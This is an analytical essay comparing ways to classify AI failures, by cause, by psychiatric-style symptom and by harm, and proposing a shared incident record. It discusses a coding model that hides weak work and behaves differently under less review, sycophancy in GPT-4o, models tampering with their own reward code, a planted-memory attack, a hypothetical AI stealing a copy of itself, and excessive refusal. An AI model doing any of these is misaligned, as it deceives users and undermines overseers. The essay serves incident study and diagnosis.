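Shah and colleagues name two sources of misalignment. In specification gaming, the reward or the training data encourages something the designers didn't want. In goal misgeneralization, the model learns a goal that fits its training but leads to unwanted behavior in new situations. The coding model could be an example of both. The specification is flawed because it rewards the model for code that goes into use, even if the code has subtle problems. As long as reviewers catch most bad code, a model whose goal is to write good code will behave much the same as one whose only goal is to get its code accepted. Their behavior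 differs when the company trusts the model and reviews its code less.

GPT-4o's sycophancy has a plausible fault at every stage from training to use. The thumbs-up votes rewarded the wrong thing, training made flattery more likely, OpenAI released the model without a test for sycophancy, and some people then talked to the model for weeks. A taxonomy should let a team record several stages, because each suggests a different repair and choosing only one would lose information about the rest.

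Classifying failures by their source can also reveal connections that other schemes miss. Shah and colleagues cite an experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained models in settings where they could gain reward through minor specification gaming, such as telling users what they wanted to hear. The models occasionally went on to tamper with their own code to change their reward. Flattery and tampering do different kinds of harm, so a list of harms would separate them, but the experiment suggests that training that encourages one can lead to the other.

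*M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026), a case report format that borrows from medicine, also classifies failures by their cause. Two models may invent facts, one because its training data contained errors and the other because it was instructed to answer even when unsure. The first needs retraining and the second needs new instructions. Doctors faced a similar problem when they grouped fevers by how often the fevers recurred, because malaria and typhoid can produce the same pattern but need different treatments.

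An advantage of this approach is that researchers can often check a diagnosis by experiment. In one of Jeong's experiments, a model cooperated 95 percent of the time in a game of trust, but only 20 percent of the time after it received competitive instructions. The instructions had far less effect on its play in chess. An employer could check a biased screener in a similar way by running the same matched pairs with several prompts. If the gap appeared with only one prompt, that prompt would be the likely cause, but if it appeared with all of them, the fault would more likely be in the model.

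Knowing the cause of a failure doesn't always settle which remedy to use. Jeong describes an agent that received 76 ambiguous instructions over 30 days, asked no clarifying questions, and interpreted 54 percent of the instructions correctly. Jeong blames the agent's training, but reports that adding a rule about clarification to its instructions reduced incidents of rework to zero. According to Jeong, instructions can at best relieve the symptoms of a problem that comes from training. Relieving the symptoms may still be worthwhile while a developer works on a better fix, as OpenAI did before it rolled back GPT-4o.

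Jeong's evidence is also thin. M-CARE has 20 cases, and eight of them come from one agent that reported on its behavior on a social platform. Only one case rests on a controlled experiment, and no other group has replicated any of the cases. Jeong attributes GPT-4o's failure to successive rounds of training on human feedback, a more definite explanation than OpenAI's early assessment. One case belongs to two categories, and Jeong reports no test of whether other people would classify the cases the same way.

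### Classifying by symptom

When a team first discovers a failure, usually nobody knows the cause, and the model's behavior is the only evidence. *Psychopathia Machinalis* (2025) gives such behavior names modeled on psychiatric diagnoses. It describes 32 dysfunctions on seven axes, which include failures of knowledge, reasoning, alignment and values.

This works rather well for a delusional spiral, which fits "symbiotic delusion syndrome", in which an AI and its user reinforce a shared delusion. But sycophancy also matches "parasitic hyperempathy", in which an AI puts a user's comfort ahead of accuracy, and the two categories are on different axes. A team could reasonably use both names, "parasitic hyperempathy" for the sycophantic habit and "symbiotic delusion syndrome" for the spiral it can lead to.

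Several categories partly match concealed poor work. "Covert capability concealment" means an AI hides how much it can do, so it fits a model that underperforms on purpose. It does not fit a model that did its best and then lied about the result, because that model is hiding how little it did. "Falsified introspection" covers an AI's lies about its own reasoning, and "synthetic confabulation" covers plausible falsehoods in general. An investigator would have to know what the model could have achieved before choosing among these categories.

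Group bias is harder to classify. The descriptions of the seven axes don't mention it, perhaps because a diagnosis describes what is wrong with an individual, while the screener's bias shows up only when someone compares many decisions. One of the paper's examples does involve race. Google's Gemini drew Vikings as Black and Asian, and the paper's suggested diagnoses include "hypertrophic superego syndrome", or excessive moral caution. That diagnosis may explain Gemini's behavior, but an auditor couldn't use it to find out whether a screener passes fewer applicants from one group.

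*Psychopathia Machinalis* is the only one of these schemes with a published test of whether people agree on the diagnoses. Twelve people, mostly with at least moderate experience of AI, read 20 short descriptions of real incidents and chose the best of three diagnoses for each. On average, 83.8 percent of their answers matched the most common answer for the incident. Kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.70 for one pair of experts.

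These figures are encouraging but easy to overestimate. Each rater's answer counts toward the most common answer, so 12 people guessing at random among three options would still match it about 48 percent of the time. The raters also had a much easier task than an investigator would, because someone had already reduced 32 diagnoses to three. With the full list, they could have confused many more pairs of diagnoses. A kappa from one pair of raters on 20 cases is a very rough estimate.

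A symptom can suggest where to look for a remedy, but one symptom may have many causes. Psychiatrists have a similar problem, since many disorders occur together and the same drug may help with several. *Psychopathia Machinalis* lists likely causes and possible remedies for each dysfunction, but its test didn't measure whether a correct diagnosis leads to a better repair.

A psychiatric name may also imply more than the evidence supports. Jeong and *Psychopathia Machinalis* both stress that their terms are only analogies. According to *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026), researchers making a literal claim would have to show that the machine's history changed it, that only a process shared with people explains the change, and that no rival human process fits better. For GPT-4o, they could probably show that training changed the model. But a reward for pleasing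 answers explains the change without psychiatry, so there would be no particular reason to expect a treatment that works for people to work for the model.

### Classifying by harm and victim

People harmed by an AI model, and the regulators who hear from them, may care more about the harm than about what went wrong inside the model. Slattery and colleagues have a second taxonomy that sorts harms into seven domains and 24 subdomains. They had hoped to produce a single taxonomy but couldn't merge lists of causes with lists of harms.

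The screener is the easiest to place here because "unfair discrimination and misrepresentation" is one of the subdomains, though someone classifying it might hesitate between that and "unequal performance across groups". A delusional spiral could come under false or misleading information, overreliance and unsafe use, or AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones. The coding model could also come under conflicting goals or, if the main problem is bad code, lack of capability. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that a risk may belong to several domains, but they record only the most relevant one.

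This choice affects the counts. In the AI Incident Database, the five largest domains contain 948 of 988 classified incidents, which leaves about 40 for the other two. One of those two is human-computer interaction, which covers emotional dependence. Someone who counted only that domain's incidents to see whether chatbots foster unhealthy attachments would miss every case that the classifier put under misinformation or system failures.

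Listing harms is probably the best of the four approaches for discovering failures. A team can ask whether its product could isolate users or treat a group unfairly without knowing how that would happen, and the answers can supply the losses that STPA starts from. A long list helps because most frameworks are short. The average one in the repository covers 8 of the 24 subdomains. In an earlier version with 65 frameworks, *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), 63 percent of the documents mentioned unfair discrimination but only 32 percent mentioned overreliance. A team that picked one of those frameworks at random would probably have found nothing on emotional dependence.

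Recording the victim, as Li and colleagues did for their 499 incidents, also helps, because a team that has to name everyone who could be harmed is less likely to forget people who never use the product.

But knowing the type of harm doesn't help much in choosing a remedy. A user might come to believe a false health claim because a company planted it in the chatbot's memory, because the training data was wrong, or because the chatbot agreed with something the user already suspected. These causes need almost entirely different repairs, even though the harm is the same.

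### A separate taxonomy or a shared one

Researchers have good reasons to build a taxonomy for alignment failures alone. They need to ask questions that a security form doesn't cover, such as what the reward encouraged and whether the model would behave differently with less oversight. Shah and colleagues point out that misalignment is a property of the model, so researchers can assess it, at least for particular inputs, by examining the model alone. To assess misuse, mistakes and structural risks, they have to look at how people use the model. Specialists who study models might therefore want categories based on rewards, learned goals and deception, and wouldn't gain much from sharing a list with people who study phishing.

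Security could also dominate a shared scheme. Kumar and colleagues found that people often mistook machine learning failures for traditional attacks. If a shared form included a field for the attacker, some analysts would feel obliged to identify one.

However, a team often has to file a report before it knows whether there was an attacker. For example, if thumbs-up votes had made ChatGPT more flattering, the team might not yet know whether the votes were honest or fake. With separate taxonomies, it would have to find out before it could choose which one to use. Some cases also belong in both, such as Shah and colleagues' hypothetical misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help it steal a copy of itself.

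Separate lists could hide conflicts between remedies too. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a model that does what people want is also more useful to people who want to do harm. They think alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle. But a team that tracked only alignment failures could count a change as progress even if it increased the risk of misuse. Bales's polycrisis depends on connections of this kind, because its severity comes from the interaction between attacks, accidents and economic change.

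The case for a shared scheme is stronger, provided it doesn't force each failure into a single class. All four approaches had trouble with at least one of the three cases, but they are mostly used to answer different questions. A record can therefore have a field for each, with the attacker as an optional field. The table shows how a team might fill in this record for the three cases and for the attack on a chatbot's memory.

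| Field | Planted memory | Delusional spiral | Biased screener | Concealed poor work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm and victim | Users get slanted advice | The user becomes ill, and family and friends suffer too | One group of applicants gets fewer interviews | Users rely on faulty code |
| Behavior | Favors the planted site | Keeps supporting a false belief | Passes one group less often | Presents weak work as sound |
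| Where the fault arose | Deployment: the memory accepts outside text | Reward, release tests and long use | Probably the training data | Reward for code that goes into use |
| Attacker, if any | The company that wrote the link | None known | None known | Possibly the model |
| Evidence | One entry in a log | A whole conversation | Many paired decisions | The work, compared with what the model said about it |

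The team can complete the rows for harm and behavior on the first day and leave the fault open until someone has investigated. "None known" is a better entry than a blank because it shows that somebody checked. The fault field should accept several answers, and alignment specialists can use their own terms there, such as goal misgeneralization, without asking everyone else to learn them. For the screener, the record describes a pattern rather than an event. The form has to allow this, or it will exclude group bias, as databases that accept only specific incidents largely do.

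A record like this would be more useful for finding remedies than any single classification, because the behavior and the fault together suggest a test and a repair. To discover failures, a team could ask how a fault at each stage could cause each harm. Since 24 kinds of harm and four stages make 96 pairs, the team would need to start with the harms most relevant to its product. It would have to consider combinations of harms separately, because a record of a single failure can't show how several would interact.

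It is still unclear whether independent coders would agree, but this would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could give a few hundred real cases to coders who did not help design the form, offer them every option instead of three, and report agreement for each field. Coders would probably agree most about behavior and least about intent. If they disagreed about whether a model counts as an attacker, the designers could replace that entry with questions that are easier to check, such as whether the model's report contradicted its own log.
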